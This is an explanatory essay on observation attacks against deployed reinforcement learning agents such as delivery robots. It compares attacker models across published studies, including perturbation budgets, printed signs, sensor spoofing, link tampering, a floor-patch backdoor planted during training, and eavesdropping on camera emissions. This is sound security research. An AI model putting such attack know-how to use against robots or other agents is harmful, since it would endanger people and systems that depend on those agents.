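# What a real attacker can do to the observations of a deployed reinforcement learning agent

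## How a deployed agent gets its observations, and what an attacker may have

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The program and any machine it controls are together called an agent. After training, the deployed agent acts on the data it receives, such as camera images, sensor readings, the screen of a game or a stream of prices. Anyone who can alter those data can change what the agent does without touching its program. Researchers call this an observation attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five possible targets, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the trained program.

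In most published observation attacks, the attacker can rewrite the agent's input at will. A real attacker has to gain access to that input somewhere between the world and the agent's program, usually without a copy of the program and often with very little time.

### A delivery robot and its loop

A delivery robot on a city pavement might have a camera, a satellite navigation receiver, a motion sensor that measures acceleration and turning, and a wheel-speed sensor. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar robot that was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and sent on kilometre-long mock deliveries in Zurich and Seville. Amazon has since bought Rivr, a delivery-robot company from the same ETH Zurich laboratory (Nugent, 2026, *Amazon buys ETH robotics spinout Rivr*).

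At each step *t*, the world is in some state *s*, which covers where the robot and the pedestrians are and how fast everything moves. The robot can't access the state directly and gets only an observation *o* from its sensors. The policy π is the trained function that maps the observation to an action *a*, here a speed and a steering command. The action moves the robot, the world enters a new state, and the sensors produce the next observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal version of this loop, the partially observable Markov decision process.

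During training, every step also yields a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. For a small indoor robot, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that rises with forward speed up to 0.36 metres per second and drops by 10 when the robot leaves its track. After training, the policy no longer needs the reward, so only observations and actions remain in the loop.

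This loop makes an attack on an agent different from an attack on a program that labels photographs. A wrong label doesn't affect the program's later inputs, but a wrong steering command moves the robot and so changes what it observes afterwards, even if the attacker doesn't alter those observations. The loop can also help the robot, since a good policy may steer back if the next frame is clean.

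### From the pavement to the policy

Suppose a parked scooter blocks half the pavement. Light from it reaches the camera's sensor, which turns the light into numbers. The driver, the program that operates the camera, packs the numbers into an image. A message bus (software that passes data between a robot's programs) or a network link then carries the image to the computer that runs the policy. That computer does not have to be on the robot. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a small onboard computer handled the sensors and a separate workstation ran the policy, so every observation left the robot before the policy could act on it.

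Preprocessing comes next. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for sidewalk delivery robots. The policy learned from human driving and human corrections rather than from reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but its input is typical. The robots' cameras recorded 20 frames a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the policy takes frames of 352 by 128, about 2 per cent as many pixels. Each input combines 11 consecutive frames, half a second of video, with a satellite-navigation goal and an estimate of the robot's own position and heading.

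The observation channel consists of the scene, sensor, driver, bus or network, preprocessing and stored frames. Shrinking the image can average away a change made to a few pixels at the camera, but a change made after the shrinking reaches the agent intact. An attacker who alters only the newest frame in the stack controls one eleventh of the video input, but that frame stays in the stack until eleven newer ones have arrived. Some policies have longer memories. The navigation policy of Lee and colleagues receives 20 earlier positions at intervals of 50 centimetres, so a false position could stay in its input for up to 10 metres of travel, or about six seconds at the robot's average speed.

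A robot may also carry a sensor whose readings are not part of the observation. The Zurich robot had a satellite navigation antenna, but it found its position by matching laser scans to a map the team had made beforehand, because this was more reliable among tall buildings. Faking the satellite signal would probably have had little effect on its steering. In the robot of He and colleagues, the satellite-navigation goal does go into the policy, but the designers knew it was very noisy and built the network to limit its influence.

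### The perturbed observation

The standard model of an attack skips all of this machinery and adds something to the end result. The agent under attack, the victim, receives

õ = o + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry *i*,

and acts on õ, while the world carries on from its true state. The added δ is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single input value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker make each one lighter or darker by a hundredth. The same budget on a position in metres is one centimetre, so a single ε across a mixed set of sensors means little until one knows the units.

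Recent research still uses this threat model. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker has the model's weights. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the attacker, unlike the victim, knows the true state, and it explicitly excludes larger changes that alter the content of an image.

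A change of a hundredth or a thousandth in each input can matter because the effects add up. Suppose the policy computes a score for each action and takes the highest. Let *g* be the gap between the score for "go straight" and the score for "turn left", and suppose for simplicity that *g* is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights wᵢ. Adding δ changes the gap by the sum of the wᵢδᵢ. The attacker does most damage by lowering every input that has a positive weight by ε and raising every input that has a negative weight by ε. The contributions then all reduce the gap, by a total of ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

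For one colour frame of 352 by 128 pixels, that sum has 135,168 terms. If all the weights have the same size *m*, a budget of 0.001 is enough to shrink the gap by about 135*m*, as much as changing 135 well-chosen numbers from 0 to 1. If the gap was smaller than that, the robot turns left. If the policy outputs a steering angle instead of choosing from a list, the same changes shift the angle. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the result by only about 0.37*m*. The attacker therefore needs the signs of the weights, which is why access to the policy, or to something that resembles it, has had so much attention.

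*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) brought this attack to reinforcement learning. The team trained policies for four Atari games with three different algorithms. Neural networks often behave like weighted sums over a surprisingly wide range around a given input, so the team computed, for each pixel, which direction of change made the policy's preferred action less likely, and moved the pixel by ε in that direction. With ε set to 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the policy's weights. In two other settings, the attacker had no weights and computed the perturbation on a surrogate, a separately trained model that stands in for the victim. The attack was weaker when the surrogate came from the same training algorithm with a different random start, and weaker still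 when it came from another algorithm, but it did considerable harm in most games. An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 vanishes if anything in the channel rounds the frame to that format. To deliver such a change, an attacker would have to alter the values after the last such rounding, just before they enter the policy.

### What "black-box" leaves open

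Huang and colleagues called both of their surrogate scenarios black-box, although in one of them the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture. The US standards agency, NIST, would class that attacker as "gray-box" under its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). It reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, who may still be able to send queries. A query is an input the attacker chooses and runs through the victim to see the output.

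Later papers use "black-box" in other senses. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker cannot look inside the policy but can practise in the unattacked environment and see states, actions and rewards. The paper describes such access as easy to get in the real world. That may be true for a video game sold in shops, but an attacker of the delivery robot would need a good copy of the street and the operator's private formula for rewards, which the robot has no reason to compute once deployed.

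The attack by Fan and colleagues needs no queries. Their attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, which need not come from the victim, and a practice environment that matches the task. During the attack, though, the attacker reads every observation and can change every number in it. On the physical robot, the team added the perturbation to 128 numbers that an encoder had computed from the camera image, and to the measured speed and turning rate. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the software, and they did not try to fool the camera from outside.

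The most restricted attackers appear in work on teams of agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies one attacker who can read and alter the agents' observations but never learns their actions, and another who can alter the observations without seeing either the observations or the actions.

| Attacker | Has beforehand | Reads during the attack | Can alter |
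|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, same algorithm | Training environment, algorithm, settings, architecture | Each input | Whole input |
| Huang and colleagues, other algorithm | Training environment | Each input | Whole input |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | Unattacked environment | States, actions, rewards | Whole observation |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 recorded episodes, matching environment | Each observation | Whole observation |
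| Andam and colleagues, reading | Earlier observations of the team | All agents' observations | All agents' observations |
| Andam and colleagues, blind | Number of agents, size and range of the observations | Nothing | All agents' observations |

These attackers have little in common except write access, the ability to change what the victim observes. Each of them can alter the whole observation at every step. Andam and colleagues say that how an attacker gets this ability is outside their subject. They compare their blind attacker to someone who feeds a sensor false satellite or laser signals, but their attacker seems more powerful than that. A false satellite signal shifts a position, while the blind attacker adds a chosen offset to nearly every number that every member of a team receives.

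### Knowledge, reading, writing and time

Engineers who study attacks on power grids and water systems treat these abilities separately. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three resources: prior knowledge of the physical system, its controller and its alarm; the signals the attacker can read while the system runs; and the signals the attacker can change. At step *k* the attacker's interference is a function *g*(K, Iₖ) of the prior knowledge K and the data Iₖ gathered so far.

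Different attacks need different combinations of system knowledge, read access and write access. Blocking a signal needs neither knowledge nor read access. If someone jams the link from the robot's camera, and the software responds to missing data by reusing the last frame, the policy keeps steering by an old image. A replay attack needs read and write access but no knowledge of the system. The attacker records the camera feed on an empty pavement and plays it back when the pavement is full. Other attacks need perfect knowledge but no read access. The attacker works out in advance a series of false motor commands whose effects never show up in the sensor readings.

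Write access gets an exact form as well. Teixeira and colleagues write the corrupted signal as

ỹ = y + Γb,

where *b* holds the attacker's changes and Γ is a table of zeros and ones that marks the channels within reach. Say the delivery robot's observation has one number per sensor, in the order camera, position, motion, wheel speed. For an attacker who can reach only the satellite receiver, Γ is the column (0, 1, 0, 0), and the policy receives the true camera, motion and wheel readings with a position that is off by *b*. The usual attack on a reinforcement learning agent corresponds to a Γ that lets through a change to everything.

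The control engineers also consider an attack unnoticed if the readings stay consistent enough not to trigger an alarm, however large each change is. The replayed video of the empty pavement would exceed any reasonable ε and still look normal. But replay may be detected when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. If the video was recorded while the robot stood still and the wheel sensor shows it moving at walking pace, the robot can detect the mismatch, provided it compares the two.

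*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scheme is still in use. Much of the work it reviews assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker knows the system fully. For the other resources, the paper uses the number of components an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to how likely an attack is, with fewer components meaning a likelier attack. By that measure, an attack that needs all four of the robot's sensors is less pressing than one that needs only the satellite receiver, even if the four-sensor attack does more damage in a test.

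NIST's categories only partly overlap with these. Its "testing data control" is write access, and its white-, gray- and black-box categories describe how much the attacker knows. NIST does not list read access separately among its six capabilities, although it notes that access to the data can make an attack stronger. The closest capability is query access, which suits a model behind a web service but fits the robot poorly. Someone who taps the robot's message bus may be able to read every frame and steering command without being able to submit any frames.

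None of these schemes limits the attacker's computing time. In *g*(K, Iₖ) the attacker reads the data of step *k* and interferes at the same step, which is harmless in a simulator because the simulation can pause during the calculation. A robot on a street keeps moving. The control period is the interval between a policy's decisions. For Lee and colleagues, it is 100 milliseconds for the navigation policy and 20 milliseconds for the policy that drives the legs and wheels. In the simulated attacks of Fan and colleagues, the attacker has to read the observation, run 25 rounds of calculation through three models and deliver the altered version within one control period. The attack delay is the time from the attacker's reading of the scene to the arrival of the perturbation. When it is longer than the control period, each perturbation lands on a later frame than the one the attacker computed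 it for.

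## Which parts of the observation an attacker can change

To describe an attacker's write access properly, one has to say which input values the attacker can touch, what they can turn those values into, and at which steps. The control engineers' table Γ covers only the choice of values. For the rest, let Rₜ be the reachable set, meaning every perturbation that the attacker can really produce at step *t* from the place where they got in. An attack then has to satisfy

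δₜ ∈ Rₜ.

Most papers on reinforcement learning require |δᵢ| ≤ ε, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th component of the observation. The perturbations that meet this condition form the ε-ball. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses B(o) for the set of perturbed observations it allows around *o*. An experimenter fixes such a set by choosing a number, but the set a real attacker can reach depends on the lens, radio link or password in the way.

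### Six entry points

*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) sorts an agent's weak points by component: the environment, the sensors, the memory of past experience and the actuators that carry out actions. For an outsider, how far they have to intrude matters more than which component they attack. The table is ordered by level of intrusion, from a passer-by to someone who controls the delivery robot's computer.

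| Entry point | What it reaches on the delivery robot | How long the change lasts | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the environment | Pixels and distance readings that show the attacker | While the attacker stays in view | A place on the pavement |
| Altering the physical scene | Pixels that show the altered object, and distance readings if it has depth | Until someone removes it, but only seconds per passing robot | A few minutes on the robot's route |
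| Sending false signals to a sensor | Values computed from that sensor | While the transmitter is in range | Suitable equipment and a position near the robot |
| Altering messages in transit | Every value that crosses the link | While the attacker holds the link | A position on the link, and the keys if the messages carry signatures |
| Editing a shared database | Values the robot looks up, such as map entries | Until someone corrects the record | An account with permission to write |
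| Writing to the agent's memory | Everything, including stored frames | Until someone finds the intruder | Control of the robot's computer |

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian, who can walk in front of a robot but cannot "add noise to arbitrary pixels, or make a building disappear". Similarly, a trader can place orders that show up in a trading agent's data but cannot alter anyone else's orders. In the paper's simulated wrestling matches, the opponent's joint positions make up 15 or 24 of the numbers the victim agent receives, depending on the type of body, and the opponent can change them only by moving.

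In the standard model, which *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses, the attacker falsifies only the observation. A participant in the environment also changes the true state, as when a pedestrian blocks the pavement in front of a delivery robot. The robot is right to stop, so an attacker can delay the delivery this way without fooling the policy.

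An attacker can tape a printed sign to a lamp post and leave before the robot arrives. A flat sign changes the colours in the robot's camera image but hardly affects the distances in its laser scan. A cardboard box changes both, but the attacker can't choose the two changes separately because they come from the same box.

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal, and it affects one sensor at a time. A counterfeit satellite signal can shift the robot's estimated position, which is two or three numbers, but it does not change the camera image. How precisely the attacker can control the shift depends on the receiver and on how the robot's software combines the position with other readings. The attacker also has to follow the robot or wait along its route.

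An attacker who can alter messages in transit has much finer control, because they can write any value that the message format can hold. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) suggests that an attacker could tamper wirelessly with images on their way from a robot to a computer, or install a virus in the software that processes the camera's photographs. If the sidewalk robot's software used the whole camera frame, about 46 camera pixels would go into each pixel that the policy receives. An attacker who knew how the software shrinks the image could set all 46 to produce nearly any small image they liked. Shrinking therefore offers little protection against this attack, though it might wipe out a stray change to one pixel. Signing the messages does offer protection, because an attacker without the keys can't pass off an edited frame as genuine,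 although they can still delay or drop frames.

Papers sometimes model an attack at one entry point and give a real-world example at another. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) studies an agent that directs simulated troops. Its attacker intercepts and edits the observations before the agent receives them. The paper suggests that in the real world this could happen through compromised battlefield sensors that transmit corrupted data. A compromised sensor lets an attacker falsify whatever it measures, but not edit the other sensors' reports, which the formal attacker can do.

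An attacker who can edit a shared database can exactly control a few values in the observation without any contact with the robot. For instance, moving a stretch of the Zurich robot's map by a metre could shift the robot's estimated position by about a metre every time it passed that stretch, and every other robot that loaded the map would have the same error. The edit could not change the camera image, and it would have to pass any checks the database runs on new entries.

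The last entry point is the memory of the computer that runs the policy. When a new frame reaches the sidewalk robot's policy, ten older ones are already in memory. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider it unrealistic to let an attacker rewrite stored frames, and add that anyone who could do so would not need to compute perturbations. Their own attacker may read the memory but not write to it. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, similarly let their attacker alter the incoming observation but not the agent's internal representation of its surroundings. For attacks during training, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) also distinguishes falsifying data on the way to the learner from breaking into the buffer where the learner keeps them.

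It is easy to overlook that an attack requires changing frames already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal test universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every input. One version, UAP-S, has a different pattern for each position in the stack of frames. A frame arrives with the pattern for the newest position, but one step later it is the second newest and needs a different pattern, so the attacker has to rewrite it in memory. The other version, UAP-O, adds the same pattern to every frame, so an attacker on the camera link could deliver it without access to the memory.

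### What a printed sign can set

Partial control is the normal condition for everyone in the upper rows of the table. Take an attacker who puts up a printed sign beside the delivery robot's route. Let *x*ₜ be the clean camera frame at step *t* and *p* the picture on the sign. The perturbation of the frame is

δₜ = Mₜ ⊙ (Vₜ(p) − xₜ).

Here Mₜ is a mask that is one for each pixel the sign covers and zero elsewhere, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and Vₜ(p) is the picture as it appears from the robot at time t, including the effects of perspective, daylight and the camera. For the wheel speed, δ is zero.

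The attacker chooses the picture *p* only once, while the robot's path and the weather determine Mₜ and Vₜ. Suppose the robot travels at 1.7 metres per second, records 20 frames per second, and sees the sign from 10 metres away until it is 2 metres away. It records about 94 frames of the sign, which becomes five times as wide in the image. The same picture has to work in enough of those frames to change where the robot goes.

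This reachable set involves far fewer values than the ε-ball but allows much larger changes to them. If the sign covers 20 by 20 pixels of the 352 by 128 that the policy receives, the attacker can change 1,200 of 135,168 colour values, less than 1 per cent. But ink can turn a light pixel dark, a change hundreds of times larger than a budget of 0.001, so most of the possible perturbations to the sign lie outside the ball.

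In the simple weighted-sum example from the previous section, a small visible object can shift the gap between two actions more than an invisible change to the whole frame. With all weights of size *m*, a budget of 0.001 on the whole frame shifted the gap by about 135*m*. Suppose the sign replaces a mid-grey patch of wall, so that each of its 1,200 values can move by 0.5 in either direction. An attacker who can set every pixel of the sign and knows whether each weight is positive or negative can shift the gap by 600*m*.

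An attacker can't control each pixel of a distant sign separately. Suppose that blur and movement leave control only over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. The sign then has 16 blocks with three colour values each, or 48 settings. Changing a colour value shifts every pixel in the block in the same direction, so the effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel. If those weights are arranged without a spatial pattern, most of the effect cancels and the shift falls to roughly 97*m*, about a sixth of the earlier figure. Real networks do respond to patterns larger than a pixel, so the loss would probably be smaller, but coarser control still reduces the effect an attacker can get from the same area of wall.

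Limiting how many pixels an attacker changes does not limit which pixels they can reach. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) restricts its attacker to a small number of pixels in selected frames of Atari games, but lets the attacker choose the pixels and the frames. To choose any pixel in any frame, the attacker needs write access to all of them, which a sticker would not provide.

An image encoder makes it even harder for the attacker to control the policy's input. The encoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, which some policies receive instead of the pixels. If the delivery robot had an encoder E, the sign would change the policy's input by E(x + δ) − E(x). Changing one pixel usually shifts many of the encoder's outputs together. To raise only the seventeenth output, the attacker would need a pattern whose effects on all the others cancel out, and would need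 to know the encoder well to find it. With 128 outputs and 48 printable settings, such a pattern will not normally exist, because 48 settings cannot control 128 numbers independently.

In a test on a small indoor robot, Fan and colleagues gave their attacker this independent control over the policy's input. In the main trials, the attack could change every number in that input by up to 0.1 at every step. It ran on the same workstation as the policy and sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 drives. If the policy takes speed in metres per second, an error of 0.1 is more than a quarter of the robot's speed limit of 0.36 m/s, and a sign on a wall would not cause that error. The result is good evidence about an intruder inside the control software, but very little evidence about an attacker who can only put up printed signs.

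### A patch on the floor

One team has tried partial control on a real robot, although with a victim that it had prepared beforehand. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Its policy receives an image *x* of 84 by 84 pixels and 36 distance readings, here called ℓ. The attacker can turn (x, ℓ) into (x̃, ℓ), where

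x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

which is the formula for the sign without the perspective. In training, the patch *p* covers 16 by 16 pixels near the bottom of the image, 3.6 per cent of it. In the real tests it is a print on the floor.

The team says the difficulty is that the policy receives different laser readings each time it receives an image of the same patch. Its total input is never quite the same, so a patch that works at one point on the route may fail at another. The laser readings are beyond the attacker's control only because the patch is flat. A box would change some of them, but the attacker would have to accept whatever combination of image and distances it produced.

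The attack is a backdoor, a weakness that the attacker plants during training. The team added patches to 5 per cent of the training steps and taught the policy to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop whenever a patch appeared. An ordinary policy has not learned these responses. The experiment therefore shows what input a print on the floor can deliver to a moving robot's policy, but not whether a black-box attacker could mislead a policy that nobody had tampered with.

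With the printed patch present, the robot carried out the planted behaviour in 83.5 per cent of trials, against 21.3 to 57.0 per cent for three earlier backdoor methods. Without a patch, it still reached its goal 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a policy with no backdoor. In a repeat test on a policy trained with another algorithm, the patch worked in 76.3 per cent of trials.

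Most of the improvement came from training with many different patches, which a generator produced. When the team trained with a single fixed patch instead, the success rate fell to 43.4 per cent. Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to the uncontrolled laser readings, but their evidence is indirect. The generator takes into account the camera image but not the laser readings. Leaving out the simulated changes in brightness, size and angle also lowered the success rate, to 56.7 per cent. The team did not test an attacker who controlled the laser too, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the second sensor and how much from the ordinary problem of recognising a piece of paper from a moving robot.

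The attack itself used only one printed patch on the floor. The victim's training had used varied patches, which taught the policy to respond to a whole family of them. An attacker who can't change the training has to find a single picture that happens to work on a policy that wasn't trained to respond to it.

### How easy is write access to get?

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives the most confident answer, calling its white-box setup "common and easily satisfied in the real world". In this setup, the attacker tries out perturbations on the victim's input and records the resulting states, actions and rewards. The paper's justification is that an attacker can typically see the states, actions and rewards when launching an attack. This is close to circular, since anyone launching an observation attack must have some access already. Seeing this information also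 doesn't imply being able to change the input. For example, someone on the pavement can watch a robot turn left without being able to alter the pixels it receives.

The paper cites two references for the claim, both of which propose attack methods. Its own experiments run in simulation, on Atari games, body control and a football game. Across the six entry points, the claim holds for someone who runs the victim on their own computer and for an intruder who controls the victim's computer. It may partly hold on an unprotected link, which carries observations and perhaps commands but probably not rewards. It does not hold for pedestrians, sign-makers or people with a satellite transmitter.

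Andam and colleagues make no such claim. They set aside the question of access and leave system-level constraints and detection to later work. That seems fair, but their comparisons to real attacks are more doubtful.

They liken the attacker who reads and alters all observations to a man in the middle, someone who intercepts messages on a communication link. The comparison fits if every agent's observations cross one link to a central computer. If each robot in a team runs its own policy on its own sensors, the attacker has to break into each robot separately, and the observations may never cross a network at all. They also tested attackers who reach only some of the agents, and the attack remained strong as long as it hit at least half of them. These attackers could still change any part of each chosen agent's observation.

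The comparison between their blind attacker and sensor spoofing is weaker. The blind attack shifts entries in the observation by plus or minus ε. The number of entries it shifts is the largest power of two that fits into the observation, which is 8 of 15 in a small food-gathering game and 256 of 285 in a simulated battle with 27 agents. At the start of the battle, the attacker changes 6,912 numbers at once across all the agents. An attacker who can write to thousands of separate fields has more likely broken into the messages or the memory than spoofed the sensors, and could probably read those fields too. The blind attack tests how little information an attacker needs, but it is a poor model of someone with a transmitter.

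Gleave and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that an attacker usually can't modify another agent's observations directly, and that others who share its environment can influence what it sees only through their own actions. This is plainly right for pedestrians, drivers and ordinary traders, but it goes too far as a claim about attackers in general, because it leaves out anyone who transmits a false signal, breaks into a link or bribes an employee who has a password. The paper gives examples from driving and trading but no figures on how common such attackers are, and neither do the papers on the other side.

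Xiao and colleagues name plausible routes to the observations, including the virus and the wireless tampering, and mention earlier work on physical attacks against self-driving cars. Yet they classify all ten of their attacks on observations as not physically feasible. The only attack they classify as feasible changes the environment's dynamics, for example how slippery a road is.

The view of Gleave and colleagues is the better starting point for modeling an outsider with no accomplice. Full write access to the observation fits an intruder or an insider, and a paper that assumes it should specify which.

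The stronger assumption, that an attacker can change everything, covers the worst case only when the reachable set lies inside the ε-ball. Researchers often defend it by arguing that a policy that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who can change less. But a false satellite signal that shifts the robot's position reading by 20 metres is outside a ball of one centimetre. A black sign on a white wall likewise changes pixels by far more than a budget of 0.001, so a policy could pass every test at that budget and still follow the sign into the road.

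## What the attacker can see of the victim's inputs and behaviour

An attacker with write access usually also needs some view of the victim's current inputs in order to choose harmful new values.

In the weighted-sum example, the weights were the same for every frame, so the most harmful perturbation was too. An attacker who knew the signs of the weights did not have to see any frames. In a neural network, the effective weights change with the input. For example, brightening a pixel may favour "turn left" when the robot faces a wall and "go straight" when it faces open pavement. The attacker therefore has to read or guess the current frame before computing the signs.

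A rough guess can still help the attacker. Suppose all the weights have the same size and the attacker gets the sign right for a share *q* of the inputs. The correct changes shrink the gap between the two actions and the wrong ones widen it, which leaves 2*q* − 1 of the full effect. With 60 per cent of the signs right, the shift in the single-frame example drops from about 135*m* to 27*m*. With 50 per cent right, the attack works no better than random noise.

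### Two limits on sight

Researchers use the term "partial observability" for a limit on the victim. The delivery robot's camera cannot see around a corner, whether or not anyone is attacking it. An attacker has a separate limit, because they may see only part of what the robot receives and does. Let Λ be a table of zeros and ones that marks the signals within the attacker's view. At each step the attacker reads

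zₜ = Λ(oₜ, aₜ, rₜ),

where *o*, *a* and *r* are the victim's observation, action and reward. This table need not match Γ, which marks the signals the attacker can change. Someone with a satellite transmitter can shift the robot's position reading without ever learning what it was.

The attacker may see more of the world than the victim does. A pedestrian on the corner sees the approaching cyclist before the robot can, but can't see the robot's wheel-speed reading. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its attacker the global state and the victims' algorithms, but lets it alter the observations of only a limited number of agents. The paper argues that this setting reflects interference with sensors in deployed systems better than attacks that take over an agent or change its actions. That is reasonable for what the attacker can alter, but what it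 can see is much harder to justify, since someone who had broken into two robots would normally see only what those two robots see.

*SUB-PLAY* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the attacker trains an opponent to beat the victims in competitive games where agents see only part of the field. The opponent affects the victims by playing against them and doesn't edit their inputs, so we can infer little from its success about an eavesdropper who has to compute a perturbation from half of the victim's observation.

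### What each view allows

The table lists the attacker's views from least to most informative. Recordings come last because they differ in when the attacker sees the data.

| What the attacker sees | Who might see it on the delivery robot | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Someone transmitting from around a corner | Add noise or a pattern prepared in advance |
| Actions only | A pedestrian watching the robot steer | Choose a moment, and check whether the attack worked |
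| Rewards only | Hardly anyone, though delivery statistics come close | Check whether the attack worked, usually much later |
| Observations only | Someone tapping the camera link | Learn how observations normally develop, and compute a perturbation for the current one |
| Observation–action pairs | Someone tapping the link in both directions | Train a surrogate that imitates the policy |
| Earlier recordings of such pairs | A former employee with old logs | Train the same surrogate, but without knowing the current observation |

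An attacker can build a surrogate from recordings, but needs live access to use it. Fan and colleagues train their attack on recorded demonstrations, but it still takes the current observation as input at every step. An attacker who has only the recordings must use a universal perturbation or guess what the robot is seeing.

Actions are often the easiest signal to get, because a robot's movements are visible. A distant eavesdropper may also be able to infer them from encrypted traffic. *Can You Still See Me?* (Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja, 2022) recorded the encrypted traffic between a small robot arm and its controller, then trained a neural network to recognise seven movements along and across the arm's three axes from features such as packet length and timing. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent under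 simulated network delays and packet loss. A worse connection would be expected to make movements harder to recognise, so the higher figure may partly reflect how the samples were collected.

The arm received a separate command for each movement, about one second apart. A learned policy that sends a command of the same length every 100 milliseconds would probably reveal less. Even if the attacker inferred every action correctly, they would still not have the frame they need to perturb.

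Encrypted video has a similar leak. *Tracking without Seeing* (2026) infers the movement of objects from encrypted camera traffic, without recovering any images. An attacker could use this to learn when something is crossing in front of the robot and time a crude disturbance to match, but could not work out which pixels to brighten.

### Why a second camera is not enough

An attacker who can't tap the robot's camera could use their own, but its viewpoint would differ. Suppose the robot's camera has a 90-degree field of view, spread over the 352 columns of pixels that the policy receives, and the attacker carries an identical camera half a metre to one side, pointing the same way. A lamp post 10 metres away is displaced by about 9 columns between the two images, and a pedestrian 2 metres away by 44, so no single shift aligns the whole picture. Even a camera in exactly the right place would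 be about 3 columns off if it pointed one degree to the side.

The attacker could rebuild the scene in three dimensions and render it from the robot's position. That might be accurate enough for a perturbation made of large patches, but a fine pattern that is a few pixels out of place could have the right sign at barely half of the pixels and lose most of its effect.

The attacker may also not know how the victim preprocesses its inputs. The policy on He and colleagues' sidewalk robot takes a proportionally wider image than the camera records, so the software must either squash the image vertically or crop about a third of its height. Someone watching from the pavement cannot tell which. For Atari games, the preprocessing steps are public. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard library to convert each frame to greyscale, shrink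 it to 84 by 84 pixels and stack it with the previous three. An attacker with the same library can repeat these steps exactly.

A camera outside the robot can't record the readings of its internal sensors. An attacker can estimate wheel speed and acceleration from video, but only roughly and with some delay. Huang, Ye and colleagues noted of their floor patch that such readings vary even when the image is the same, so an attacker who sees only the image won't know how the robot will respond.

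The last gap is memory. An attacker who starts watching the sidewalk robot's video has its whole stack of frames after about half a second. Other agents have no such cut-off. *WMAttack* (2026) studies agents with a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will develop. Their policy acts on an internal state

zₜ = φ(o₁, …, oₜ, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁),

which the network φ computes from every observation *o* so far and every earlier action *u*. (Here *z* is the agent's own state, not the attacker's reading.) An attacker who arrives halfway through the journey lacks part of this history. Old frames may well lose their influence with time, but the attacker can't be sure when.

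An attacker can avoid some of these problems by reading the robot's own camera from outside. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *EM Eye* that the cable between a camera's sensor and its processor unintentionally emits radio signals. With an antenna, a software-controlled radio receiver and a laptop, they used these signals to rebuild the video as the camera recorded it. They tested 12 commercial devices and could pick up video from dash cams and home security cameras up to 5 metres away, in some cases through a wall. For smartphones the limit was 30 centimetres.

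This shows the attacker what the victim's camera sees at that moment, but not the policy's exact input, because the signal leaks before the processor has corrected the colours or shrunk the picture. The rebuilt images had no colour, wrong shades of grey and a lot of noise. A neural network then removed most of the distortion and filled in convincing colours, which is enough for spying on a room. Long and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation computed on such an image would work on the original. The short range also makes a moving target difficult to spy on. A delivery robot travelling at 1.7 metres per second stays within 5 metres of an antenna on the kerb for about six seconds.

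### Reading or writing blind in a team

Andam and colleagues study what an attacker can do without enough information to train a surrogate. They consider two attackers, one that can read the victims' observations and one that cannot. Neither has access to the victims' actions, rewards or weights, and neither can query the victims or practise in their environment.

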